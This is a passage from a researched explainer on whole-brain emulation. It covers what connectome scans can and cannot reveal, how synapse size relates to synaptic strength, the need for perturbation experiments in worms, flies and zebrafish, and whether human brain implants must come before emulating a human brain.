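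If Seung is right, we can infer little about mammals from the failure to emulate a worm from its connectome. But Ito and colleagues' untrained network is evidence against the simplest version of his view. It had separate neuron models and measured synaptic strengths for different neuron types, yet its firing rates were badly wrong. Its connections were drawn from statistics, and the actual wiring of one mouse might have worked better. Researchers could test this by simulating a mapped block of cortex, giving each neuron the measured properties of its type, supplying the block with recorded input, and comparing the activity of every simulated neuron with that of the real one. The MICrONS data don't yet allow this, because they include no recordings of inhibitory neurons and most of the axons still need proofreading.

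## Could a more detailed scan replace recordings from living brains?

A sufficiently detailed scan might replace recordings from the particular brain researchers want to copy. It probably can't replace recordings altogether, because researchers need experiments on living neurons to learn what the features in a scan mean. A preserved brain may contain all the information that determines how it would have behaved, but nobody can yet convert that information into a model's thresholds, connection strengths and time constants. The question matters most for large brains, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to cover only some of their neurons.

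### The case for preserved structure

Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation makes a detailed case for relying on brain structure in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018). He proposes that hospitals offer terminally ill patients aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in the hope that someone will later emulate their brains. Surgeons would pump the fixative glutaraldehyde through the patient's blood vessels. This kills the patient and links the brain's proteins into a mesh that holds them in place. A second chemical prevents ice from forming, so technicians can store the brain at −130°C. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the method has succeeded in a large mammal.

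To build an emulation from such a brain, researchers would first map its wiring by electron microscopy. They would identify each neuron's type from its shape, then choose the model neuron's ion channels based on experiments on other neurons of that type. They would estimate each synapse's strength from its size. Hayworth argues that small errors in the ion channels would do little harm, because a neuron's connections mostly determine what it responds to, and because competition between neurons would tend to cancel out such errors. But in a fictional passage set in 2098, he imagines that scientists also label a few important ion channels, because some memories proved hard to decode from wiring and synapse size alone.

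The evidence is mixed on how much such errors matter. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model predicted many visual responses even though it gave every neuron of a type the same properties, but Fournier and colleagues' lobster models were more sensitive to changes in ion channels than to changes in synapses.

Hayworth's plan still requires recordings, consistent with the weak reading of the claim about them. Critics had argued that if any brain could be uploaded, it should be the worm's. In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth replied that the worm is hard to simulate because researchers don't know enough about how its neurons and synapses function, and that the argument for uploading assumes decades of side experiments.

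He also asked whether researchers who knew the electrical properties of a typical worm could tell from one worm's connectome if it had learned to avoid a smell. This would be a good test of the case for structure, and an easier one than Kaufman's, because researchers would have to read only one memory and wouldn't need to simulate the worm.

### What survives when the brain falls silent

The best evidence that long-term memory doesn't depend on continuous electrical activity comes from heart and brain operations in which surgeons cool patients until their circulation stops and scalp electrodes detect no brain activity. *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, by a member of the brain-preservation company Nectome, cites a study in which 75 per cent of 109 such patients were aware, oriented and neurologically normal soon after the operation. In another study, patients with mentally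 demanding jobs and their relatives reported that the patients' thinking was very well preserved.

Something physical must therefore preserve memories while the brain is silent. But these patients' brains still had all their molecules when they restarted, including many that no current scan can identify. Their recovery doesn't show which molecules a scan must record, or that anyone could reconstruct a brain's activity from them. The Nectome post also says of the brain's physical structures that "we can't decipher them yet".

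Dendritic spines, the small knobs on dendrites that receive most excitatory synapses in cortex, show why it matters which features a scan records. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, spines on mature neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places when the tissue warms up. Something other than the visible spine must mark each place, and a wiring map made while the tissue was cold would miss that marker.

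### What neuroscientists believe

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. Only 46 per cent agreed that a specific memory could in principle be extracted from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, while 32 per cent disagreed. A majority also thought that extracting one would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This is compatible with the first answer, because molecules such as receptors help to set a synapse's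 strength.

The survey then asked for probabilities, assuming that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory emulate the animal, including its long-term memories, using recordings only from other members of its species? | 40% |
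| Could someone do so if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells? | 62% |

The respondents therefore thought that recordings from the individual would help a great deal, though many thought an emulation was possible without them. The survey had no question about emulation without recordings from any animal. Although the median was 41 per cent, answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent.

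These figures measure opinion, and only about 8 per cent of the people invited responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it was less likely to especially attract enthusiasts for brain preservation. One of the three researchers works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject. The memory specialists' median for decoding memories was 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

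Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, write that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still lacking. Carboncopies (2025) describes a study in which neurons that had been active during learning had more contact points where one axon reaches several partners, and some individual synapses had grown stronger. The neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with one another, so someone searching only for groups of interconnected neurons could have missed these physical traces of learning.

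### From the size of a synapse to its strength

Synaptic strength is the quantity researchers are closest to reading from a scan. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) tested the long-standing assumption that larger synapses are stronger, using slices of mouse cortex from the region that processes touch. According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, they inserted electrodes into two neighbouring neurons, activated one and measured the response in the other. They also injected a dye to trace both cells under a light microscope, then used an electron microscope to find and measure every synapse between them.

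Synapses' strength rose in proportion to their size. This is good support for Hayworth's plan, because electron microscopes already measure synapse size. But the experiment covered only connections between pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in one region of one species. Applying the same rule to inhibitory synapses or to human brains would require measuring how strong a synapse of a given size is in each case, which requires living tissue.

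Strength also depends on chance. In a standard description of a synapse, the average response to a spike is

average response = N · p · q

Here N is the number of sites that can release a packet of neurotransmitter, p is the probability that each site does so, and q is the response to one packet. Holler and colleagues estimated that synapses have at least 2.7 release sites on average. Suppose two synapses have three sites each, and each packet raises the receiving cell's voltage by 0.2 millivolts. If p is 0.2 at the first synapse and 0.8 at the second, the average responses are 0.12 and 0.48 millivolts, so the second is four times as strong with the same number of sites.

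*Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes older recordings from pairs of rat neurons, whose responses varied 20-fold and were only weakly related to the number of synapses. The original researchers attributed most of the variation to release probability. Branco, Marra and Staras (2010), in *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses*, note that this probability is difficult to measure directly at single synapses. Their method combines electron microscopy with a dye that synapses take up while alive and active.

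A synapse's size may still partly indicate its release probability. According to the review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, larger synapses tend to have a higher release probability, but synapses also change size spontaneously. A scan therefore records some fluctuations unrelated to what the animal learned.

*Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* supports the fly modellers' use of synapse counts as a measure of the total contact area between two neurons, but says that two connections with the same count may still differ in strength.

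### Finding transmitters in images

A scan can contain information that people can't see. Experts can't reliably tell from an electron microscope image which neurotransmitter a fly synapse uses, but Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, successfully trained an artificial neural network to do it. They collected 356 cell types whose transmitters other laboratories had identified with molecular methods, found those cells in the scan, and trained the network on images of small cubes of tissue around their synapses.

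The network identified the correct transmitter, out of six, for 87 per cent of individual synapses in neurons it had not been trained on. Taking the most common prediction across each neuron's synapses gave the correct transmitter for 94 per cent of neurons. Researchers know the transmitters of only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain, so the method lets them assign transmitters to many more neurons in a model.

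The network made more errors on some cell types than on others. It identified only a third of the known serotonin cell types in the whole-brain map, and it wrongly predicted that the mushroom body's Kenyon cells release dopamine. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* replaced those predictions with acetylcholine, which was possible only because biologists already knew that Kenyon cells release it. As Minnick and colleagues showed with their model, the wrong sign on a few influential neurons can change the activity of a whole region.

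Whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell depends on that cell's receptors as well as the transmitter. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* adds that researchers have no robust method for detecting modulation by neuropeptides.

Researchers might be able to train similar networks to estimate a neuron's excitability from images. For training, they would need images of neurons whose electrical behaviour had been measured before preservation.

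### Labelling proteins while tracing the wiring

Expansion microscopy can show some of these molecules directly. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) embedded mouse brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue about 16 times in each direction. A common type of light microscope could then distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 in depth. The team stained all proteins to reveal the outlines of cells and used antibodies to label particular proteins in other colours.

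To check the tracing, the team used mice in which some neurons contained a fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon without seeing the fluorescence, and their agreed tracings took a wrong path once in 0.88 millimetres. They also correctly identified 90 per cent of the spines on a set of dendrites.

The labels distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and showed one type of calcium channel and one type of glutamate receptor. The team also labelled gap junctions, but these joined support cells called astrocytes, not neurons.

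Expansion microscopy is still far from producing a full molecular map. A typical sample showed the outlines of cells and two labelled proteins, whereas a single synapse contains 1,000 to 2,000 kinds of protein. Different samples can show different proteins, but an emulation of one brain needs all the important ones in the same tissue. Swelling the tissue also destroys the features that some antibodies recognise. The largest volume imaged was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* counts the method among the advances that could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

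Even a complete count of ion channels would need converting into a model's parameters. For one type of channel, the strength of its effect on the neuron's voltage is

g = n · γ · p_open

A scan might supply n, the number of channels, but not γ, the conductance of one open channel, or p_open, the fraction of channels that are open. That fraction changes with voltage and, for many channels, with chemical tags on the protein. Researchers measure these values by putting electrodes on living membranes. They can reuse the measurements for other cells with the same channels, so they don't have to record them from the brain they intend to copy.

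Small conversion errors can still matter. If the conversion made the gain of the self-exciting neuron 5 per cent higher than its true value of 0.9, the neuron's time constant would rise from 200 to 364 milliseconds. Researchers could detect such errors by comparing predicted activity with recordings, starting with small animals whose activity they can both predict and record.

### What a frozen emulation could do

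Even perfectly measured synaptic strengths would describe only one moment. Most of the models of worms, flies and cortex keep synaptic strengths fixed throughout a run. Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies could learn to avoid an odour, but only because the team wrote a learning rule into the model.

Synapses change over several timescales, and a model with frozen synapses leaves out the slower ones.

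| Timescale | What changes | Typical frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Included |
| A fraction of a second to seconds | Temporary changes in a synapse after repeated use | Sometimes included |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Left out |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Left out |

A faithful frozen emulation of a person might recognise faces, speak and remember events from before the scan. It might follow a short conversation, as long as its neural activity could retain what had been said. Once that activity faded, it would forget the conversation. It couldn't learn a name or a skill, or permanently change its mind. It could still be useful, for instance to check whether a scan had captured a particular memory.

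### Why one scan can't reveal the rules of learning

An emulation that learns needs a rule for how each synapse changes. In simplified form, the strength w of a synapse follows

w(t+1) = w(t) + h(activity, chemistry)

A scan gives w at the moment of death, but not the rule h. Suppose one synapse is twice as strong as another. It may have grown stronger because the two neurons it joins often fired together, or because they fired together while dopamine was present. Either history could leave the same two synapses, but the animal would learn different things in the future depending on which rule its synapses follow.

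Scanning more animals helps only partly. Researchers can train a group of animals, preserve them at different times after training, and compare the averages. But imaging at this resolution destroys the tissue, so they can't see the same synapse before and after training, and differences between individuals can hide small changes.

In principle, a preserved brain contains the machinery that carries out the rule. In the early 1970s, scientists found that stimulating a synapse electrically can strengthen it for a long time, an effect called long-term potentiation. Scientific American's *Brain Scientists Finally Discover the Glue that Makes Memories Stick* describes the search for the molecules responsible. One candidate is the enzyme PKMzeta. In a 2006 study, blocking it erased rats' memories of places. Fixation should keep such enzymes in place, and a scan that uses molecular labels could show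 where they are, but not how fast they react or what they do when a neuron fires.

Adding the wrong rule could be worse than leaving the synapses frozen. Suppose the self-exciting neuron again has a gain of 0.9 and a synapse of strength 1, and that a slightly wrong rule strengthens the synapse by 0.1 per cent an hour. After about four and a half days, the product of gain and strength passes 1, and the neuron's activity grows without limit. Living brains have processes that counteract such drift, but an emulation would need the right rules for those too.

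### Three ways to find the rules

Researchers could look for these rules in measurements of whole brains, in experiments on cells, or in simulations of molecules. Brain scans such as functional MRI can follow a living person for years, but they average over thousands or millions of neurons. Many different rules for single synapses would produce the same averages, so these data are unlikely to identify the right one.

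Experiments on cells are more direct. Researchers would grow neurons of a known type from stem cells, which takes one to three months, and stimulate them in a controlled way in the presence of particular chemicals. After a set time, they would preserve the cells and measure what had changed. The measurement destroys the cell, so each cell gives only one result. A million measurements might be enough if every type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its surroundings, but researchers might need more than a hundred million if the rules depend on combinations of cell types and chemical signals. Neurons in a dish lack the natural activity of a brain, so the rules they follow may not hold in a brain.

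Molecular simulation would start from the chemistry and calculate the rule. It would show every step, and researchers could in principle adapt it to one person by changing the proteins to match that person's genes. At present it is extremely slow. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues simulated one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine, tracking about 1,000 molecules. Ten seconds of the spine's activity took roughly 2,400 hours on one processor core. At that rate, an hour of activity would take more than 860,000 core-hours, and learning involves many more molecules than this pathway does. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the computing time. But the simulation would still need measured reaction rates, and researchers would have to check its predictions by stimulating living synapses and tracking their strength for hours.

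## Which experiments on living brains must come first, and do they include brain-computer interfaces?

Researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living animals and measure the responses before anyone can build a trustworthy emulation. The evidence doesn't show that these experiments must include brain-computer interfaces in people. Implants could help check an emulation of a human brain, but they would be a prerequisite only if experiments on other brains could not supply the values that a scan doesn't capture.

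### Why recording alone can mislead

A model can fit recordings of a brain very well and still be wrong about which neurons drive which. Dean Pospisil and colleagues illustrate this in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* with two simulated neurons, X and Y. Neither affects the other, but both receive a slowly drifting input Z from a source that nobody records. In simplified form:

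X = Z + noise,  Y = Z + noise

Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of X on Y by regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts Y from X. The slope of that line is

slope = var(Z) / (var(Z) + var(noise))

where var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. If Z and the noise fluctuate equally, the slope is 0.5, although the true effect is zero. Recording for a year instead of an hour only gives the same wrong answer more precisely.

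The remedy is to add a cause that the researcher controls. If X is light-sensitive and a laser L flashes at random times, then

X = αL + Z + noise,  Y = βX + Z + noise

β = cov(L, Y) / cov(L, X)

Here α is the effect of the laser on X, β is the effect of X on Y, and cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. If a flash raises X by 2 units on average and Y by 0.6, then β is 0.3. If Y doesn't change, β is zero, even if Z strongly affects both neurons. Statisticians call L an instrumental variable. The method requires that the light affect Y only through X, so it would fail if the light also warmed Y or if the animal could see the flash.

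Recording every neuron would reduce the problem of hidden causes but not remove it, because signals from the body, neuropeptides and movement of the brain under the microscope can still make two neurons' recordings rise and fall together.

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, describe a related difficulty. Suppose neurons A and B both excite C and nearly always fire together. Recordings then reveal their combined effect on C, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes. If the difference between A's and B's activity varies only a hundredth as much as the sum, separating their effects takes 10,000 times as much data as measuring the combined effect. Stimulating A and B independently avoids this problem because they no longer fire together.

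Haspel and colleagues used simulated networks of 100 neurons to test whether stimulation helps in fitting a model. Longer recordings improved the model's predictions somewhat, but artificial stimulation improved them much more. The simulated neurons followed simple rules, so real neurons will probably be harder to model.

### How far passive data could go

The best-known estimate of how much passive data a worm model would need is 8,400 worms. It comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who extrapolated from experiments by Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*. Simeon and colleagues' networks, trained on calcium recordings from up to 284 worms, predicted each neuron's activity two-thirds of a second ahead. For the type of network that gained most from extra data, the error fell with the amount of data N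 roughly as

error ∝ N^(−0.65)

Doubling the data therefore divides the error by about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues wanted to extend good predictions from about 20 time steps to 180. If a forecast nine times as long needs an error nine times as small, it takes 9^(1/0.65), or about 30, times as much data, which matches their figure.

The target of 180 steps is modest, since it covers only two minutes. The estimate is very uncertain. The same calculation gives about 69,000 worms if it uses the slope of the network that gained least from extra data, −0.40. The number could be far higher if small errors grow exponentially, as they do in chaotic systems. Simeon and colleagues tested every network on the second halves of recordings from all 284 worms. Larger training sets included the first halves of more of those recordings, so some of the improvement may have come from training on more of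 the worms used in the test.

Even the full data set gave only a small advantage over assuming that nothing changes from one step to the next. Only recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps, clearly beat that baseline.

Of the 284 worms, 103 came from the Princeton stimulation experiments, but the networks received no information about when or where the laser had fired. So they could learn what tends to follow a pattern of activity, but not what an intervention does.

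Recording 8,400 worms is feasible. The greater problem is that a model trained on those recordings could forecast two minutes of activity and still fail to predict what happens when someone silences a neuron. The model in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) can generate postures that look just like real ones without representing how neurons affect one another. Because each experiment records only some of the worm's neurons, the model is designed to treat them as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known, so it has no connections to perturb.

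### A plan to perturb the whole worm

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs, including combinations of inputs, and to build a simulation from the results. They compare this to simulating a microchip from the known behaviour of its transistors. The plan has five main steps.

1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive.
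2. Paralyse ten worms at a time with a drug and line them up under a fast microscope.
3. Flash light over all of them, record every neuron's calcium, and identify the neurons by their coloured labels.
4. Preserve some of the worms and map their wiring and important molecules.
5. Fit a model of each neuron's response, connect the models to a simulated body, and compare its behaviour with that of real worms.

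Random labelling makes the experiment cheaper because no one has to aim a laser at single cells. With 302 neurons, about 72 per cent of worms would have one to three light-sensitive neurons, slightly fewer than the 80 per cent Haspel and colleagues expect. About 13 per cent would have none and could serve as controls.

They estimate the recording time as

time = c² · K · Δt

Δt is the time needed to measure a neuron with a single input, about 10 seconds. K is the number of quantities needed to describe a neuron's response, which they guess is 10,000. The factor c measures how unevenly the inputs vary, and they expect stimulation to keep it at 3 or below. The result is 900,000 seconds, or 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That is 250 hours, a little over ten days, not the 250 days they report.

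The estimate depends heavily on K. Haspel and colleagues consider values from 1,000 to 100,000 plausible, which would put the total between 25 and 2,500 hours. Their labelling scheme may also need many more than 900 worms. Both neurons in any given pair would be light-sensitive in only one worm in 22,500, so with 900 worms about 96 per cent of pairs would never be stimulated together. A single automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to stimulate each pair together in about two worms.

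Recordings from paralysed worms can't capture how movement feeds back into neural activity, although Haspel and colleagues would use recordings from moving worms to test the model. Their plan excludes learning because it takes longer than their experiments. The microscope would need to scan the whole worm at least ten times a second, several times faster than in the large recordings made so far.

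Boyden and Körding made a similar proposal in October 2025, with more emphasis on molecules. They would stimulate and record each worm, then map its wiring and molecules, so that researchers would not mistake differences between animals for errors in the model. To learn what the molecules do, researchers could disturb particular proteins in living cells or predict the proteins' behaviour with software similar to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They could then remove an ion channel from the model and check the model's prediction in a worm with the corresponding gene edited.

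Boyden and Körding also helped to write the 2023 plan, so the two proposals are not independent endorsements of the approach.

### Using the fly's wiring to choose experiments

An effectome is a map of which neurons affect which, and how strongly. The fly has too many neurons for researchers to measure its effectome by stimulating neurons in random combinations, so Pospisil and colleagues suggest using the connectome in two ways.

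The wiring map can provide a starting estimate of each neuron's direct effect on another. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs of neurons in the fly brain share a synapse. The method assumes that the direct effect is probably close to zero for all other pairs, and roughly proportional to the number of synapses for connected pairs. Experiments then correct these estimates, and enough data will reveal a connection even if the map has missed it.

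In a simulated fly brain of 121,327 neurons, this method reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. Pospisil and colleagues made the true effects in the simulation differ from the starting estimates. But real effects may differ from synapse counts much more than the simulated ones did, as they do in the worm, and the method would then save less time.

The connectome can also suggest which neurons to study first. Pospisil and colleagues modelled the brain as a linear network and looked for patterns of activity that would last longest or have the largest effects. For the ten strongest patterns, about 50 neurons on average accounted for most of the activity. The next 90 patterns needed about 500 neurons each, and the 900 after that about 1,500. Researchers could learn a lot from experiments on small groups of cells, but they would have to study many groups because the patterns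 weaken very gradually.

The strongest pattern belonged to a visual circuit that other researchers had recently analysed, which is a good sign. The circuit involves four types of neuron that inhibit one another and could help the fly compare motion seen by its two eyes.

So far, the evidence for the method comes from simulations. A linear model describes only the effects of small disturbances around one brain state, so researchers would have to repeat the measurements when the fly was asleep, hungry or walking. The tested version also assumes that signals arrive after a short, fixed delay, so it could miss slow neuropeptide signals. Researchers can't use a connectome to find a circuit that relies mainly on signals outside synapses, so they should also stimulate some neurons at random.

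Researchers can easily test interventions in a simulator before trying them on animals. Mahdavi and colleagues found that changing only the task changed which neurons their fly model needed. The best circuits they found for two tasks used 11 neurons in total, not counting the input and output neurons that every circuit had to keep, and only 3 of the 11 were in both circuits. Experimenters who choose their targets using one behaviour could therefore miss neurons that matter for another. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that such results describe the simulator, not the animal.

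### Why the plan doesn't scale to a mouse

A brain with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons. The worm has 45,451 pairs, or twice as many if neuron A's effect on neuron B counts separately from B's effect on A. The table shows how long it would take to stimulate each neuron once, and each pair together once, at the Princeton laboratory's rate of one stimulus every 30 seconds.

| Animal | Neurons | Pairs | Each neuron once | Each pair together once |
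|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 45,451 | 2.5 hours | 16 days |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 5 billion | 35 days | 4,800 years |
| Adult fly | 140,000 | 10 billion | 49 days | 9,300 years |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2.5 quadrillion | 67 years | 2.3 billion years |

If researchers can record the whole brain, each stimulus in the simplest experiment tests one neuron's effect on all the others, so the work grows with the number of neurons. It grows with the number of pairs of neurons only if researchers also need to know how inputs combine. They can save time by stimulating many neurons at once in independent random patterns, using faster stimuli, or testing only pairs with a common target.

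For mammals, recording is the more serious obstacle. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain's neurons. Researchers can cut a dead brain into pieces and image them in parallel, but they can't do this with a living one.

Human neurons also have many more inputs. Haspel and colleagues assume about 30 for a worm neuron and 10,000 for a neuron in human cortex. If each input acts independently, K is 10,000 for the human neuron, and their formula again gives 250 hours. If every pair of inputs can interact, K rises to about 50 million and the time increases to more than 140 years. Haspel and colleagues conclude that measuring these responses directly in people seems infeasible.

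### Learning from small animals

The proposed way around this is to learn how structure relates to function in animals where researchers can measure both, then apply what they learn to scans of larger brains. Haspel and colleagues compare a data set containing both measurements to the Rosetta Stone, which gave scholars the same text in a known and an unknown script.

Researchers moving from worm to mouse would have to transfer rules about molecules and cell types, such as "a synapse of this size with this many receptors of this type has this strength". They can't reuse the strengths fitted for individual worm connections, because a mouse has no matching neurons.

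There are good reasons to expect some findings to transfer from one species to another. Boyden and Körding point out that work on sea slugs showed how enzymes called kinases regulate synaptic strength, and work on the crab's stomach circuit showed how circuits keep themselves stable. Both principles also held in mammals. But finding a general principle that holds across species is much easier than finding a formula accurate enough to set billions of connection strengths.

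The worm is also a poor model of a mammal because its neurons use graded signals and rely heavily on signalling outside synapses. The receiving side of its synapses has only about half as many kinds of protein as a mammal's, and worm experiments can't show what the missing proteins do. Haspel and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps with brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, in which researchers can stimulate cells and measure the results.

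### The zebrafish as a test

The larval zebrafish is well suited to testing transfer because it is a vertebrate with spiking neurons, and its brain is small and transparent enough to image almost whole. Researchers have recorded about 80 per cent of the brain at once, compared with about half of the worm's nervous system. They can hold a larva in gel without anaesthetic, and it can breathe through its skin until about day 15 and go without food for long periods.

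The available data already support some models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe connectome-constrained simulations that accurately predict activity in the circuit that holds the eyes in position. Other models, connected to a virtual body, reproduce how a fish larva swims to follow moving scenery. These results show that wiring data help in modeling particular circuits within one species, but they don't test whether rules from worms or flies apply to fish.

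ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests how well models forecast roughly the next 30 seconds of neural activity, using about two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval fish. The first models beat simple baselines but left plenty of room for improvement. The researchers showed the fish various visual scenes but didn't stimulate individual neurons, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had correctly identified what causes the activity.

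A stronger test would combine several species. Researchers would learn a rule from worms and flies, then apply it without changing it to a molecularly detailed scan of a zebrafish brain. They would compare its predictions with the results of earlier experiments that stimulated neurons in the same fish. The model should do better than one with shuffled wiring and one that gives every neuron the same properties. If it needed retraining on fish, the number of fish required would show how much the worm and fly data had reduced the need for fish data.

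Nobody can run this test yet. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, but they are still proofreading the wiring. The images also contain little molecular information. Calcium imaging usually takes 1 to 30 readings a second, which is too slow to capture every spike from some of the fish's motor neurons, which fire in bursts of 40 to 50 spikes a second. Voltage imaging is fast enough and has reached tens of thousands of neurons, but only for short periods. The larva's brain is also still growing, from about 100,000 neurons to about 10 million in the adult, so researchers have to preserve each fish soon after recording it.

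Success in fish would give researchers stronger reason to think the same approach would work in mice, but would not prove it. They could test this on small pieces of mouse brain, where they can stimulate and record many of the neurons before mapping them.

### What human implants can measure

A brain-computer interface is a device that records from or stimulates a living brain and links it to a computer. The laser and microscope that the Princeton laboratory used on worms fit this definition. But people who ask whether interfaces must precede emulation usually mean implants in humans, which are far less capable than the optical tools available for small animals.

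| | Large-scale experiments in small animals | Human implants |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | About half of all neurons in the worm, about 80 per cent in larval zebrafish | Typically tens to a few thousand, out of 86 billion |
| Coverage | Most of the brain | One or a few small patches |
| Stimulation | Single chosen neurons, by light | Groups of neurons near an electrode |
| Wiring of the same brain | Possible soon after recording | Possible only after death |

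The implant that Neuralink began testing in people in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes. If each electrode recorded one neuron, the implant would record about one in every 84 million neurons in the brain. Matching the 1 per cent coverage of the largest mouse recordings would take about 840,000 such implants, or about 8,400 implants with a hundred times as many electrodes.

Stimulation is just as limited. Current from an electrode spreads to many nearby cells and to passing axons, so it can't show what a single neuron does. Optogenetics could be more precise, but it would require adding genes to a person's neurons.

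### Prerequisite, check or detour?

Implants may have to come first if every brain has important properties that neither a scan nor general rules can reveal, because researchers would then need recordings from the particular person they wanted to emulate. Under Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, recording a sample of that person's neurons might be enough. If the brain's activity had 10,000 dimensions, researchers would need to record at least 10,000 well-chosen neurons, which is about the number of electrodes in ten Neuralink implants.

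This is the best argument for developing implants as a step towards emulation, but the theory assumes that researchers know the exact strength of every connection. A person's brain activity could also have far more than 10,000 dimensions. The recorded neurons would have to be spread through the brain, whereas an implant samples cells close together, many of which may carry similar signals.

Implants are more promising as a way to check an emulation. Checking an emulation requires data from far fewer neurons than building one, just as a poll of 1,000 people can estimate the views of a country. If a model correctly predicted the responses of 70 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. An implant doesn't sample at random, so it would mainly test the region around it.

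A person who has a brain implant for medical reasons might agree to have their brain preserved after death. Researchers could then emulate the brain and test whether the emulation predicts the activity the implant recorded years earlier, including responses to stimulation. They would have to keep those recordings out of the model until the test. They would also have to find the recorded neurons in the scan, which scarring around the electrodes could make difficult, and account for changes in the brain since the recording.

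University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reports on a 2026 review, led by Ruohan Zhang, that envisages a more ambitious use for measurements of living people. Researchers would use them to keep updating a "digital twin" of a person's brain, and eventually to correct the twin by continuously comparing it with the brain. The twin would combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics about cell types and circuits, and whole-brain MRI. It might be medically useful, but most of its connections would come from statistics, so it would not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation. Continual correction could also hide errors in the model, unless researchers sometimes paused the corrections and let the model run alone.

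Implants are also arguably a detour. They are mainly meant to restore abilities such as moving a cursor or speaking, and software can learn to do this from a small sample of neurons. Like the decoder in the digital sphinx, the software needs only signals that vary with the desired output, not an accurate account of how the brain produced them. An implant that lets someone type quickly is therefore little evidence of progress towards emulation. Money spent on making implants safe for people also does little to provide aligned datasets from worms, flies and fish. However, implants and emulation research share some technology, and better electrodes would help researchers record deep in mammalian brains, where light doesn't reach well.

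On balance, implants look like a useful late check but a poor place to start. This is true even for human neurons, because researchers can measure many of their properties in organoids or in living tissue removed during surgery.

### Which steps have to come in order

Only part of the usual sequence is necessary.

| Proposed order | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb some living brains before trusting an emulation | Required | Recordings and wiring fit models with different causes |
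| Record an animal before mapping its brain | Required for aligned datasets | Mapping destroys the tissue |
| Succeed in small animals before attempting a human brain | Strongly favoured | Researchers can find errors by measuring nearly everything |
| Map the wiring before choosing which neurons to perturb | Favoured in flies, optional in worms | It reduces the number of experiments |
| Finish a mouse connectome before functional experiments | Not supported | Each can guide the other |
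| Develop human implants before emulating a human brain | Not established | General rules might replace individual recordings |

The first requirement applies to the research as a whole, not to every brain. If perturbation experiments revealed reliable rules, researchers could use those rules on a brain that nobody had stimulated.

The reasons to start with small animals are cost and risk. A team that went straight to mouse cortex would learn some things that are more relevant to people, but it would record only a fraction of each neuron's inputs, so it would struggle to tell whether an error came from a wrong rule or a missing input.

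Mapping and experiments can also advance together. *What connectomics can learn from genomics*, a 2021 essay, warns against producing a mouse connectome separately from research on genes and function. It recommends combining mapping with experiments on particular regions and behaviours, as fly researchers did while their maps were incomplete.

Researchers could use mice to test whether emulating an individual brain requires recordings from that brain. They would scan each mouse and predict how a small, well-mapped circuit would respond to stimulation, first using only the scan and rules learned from other animals, then adding recordings from that mouse. If the recordings made little difference, human implants would probably not need to come first. If the predictions failed without them, even with molecularly detailed scans, emulating a particular person would probably require a brain-computer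 interface far more capable than any that exists.

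## How long would the sequence take, and could it finish before advanced AI?

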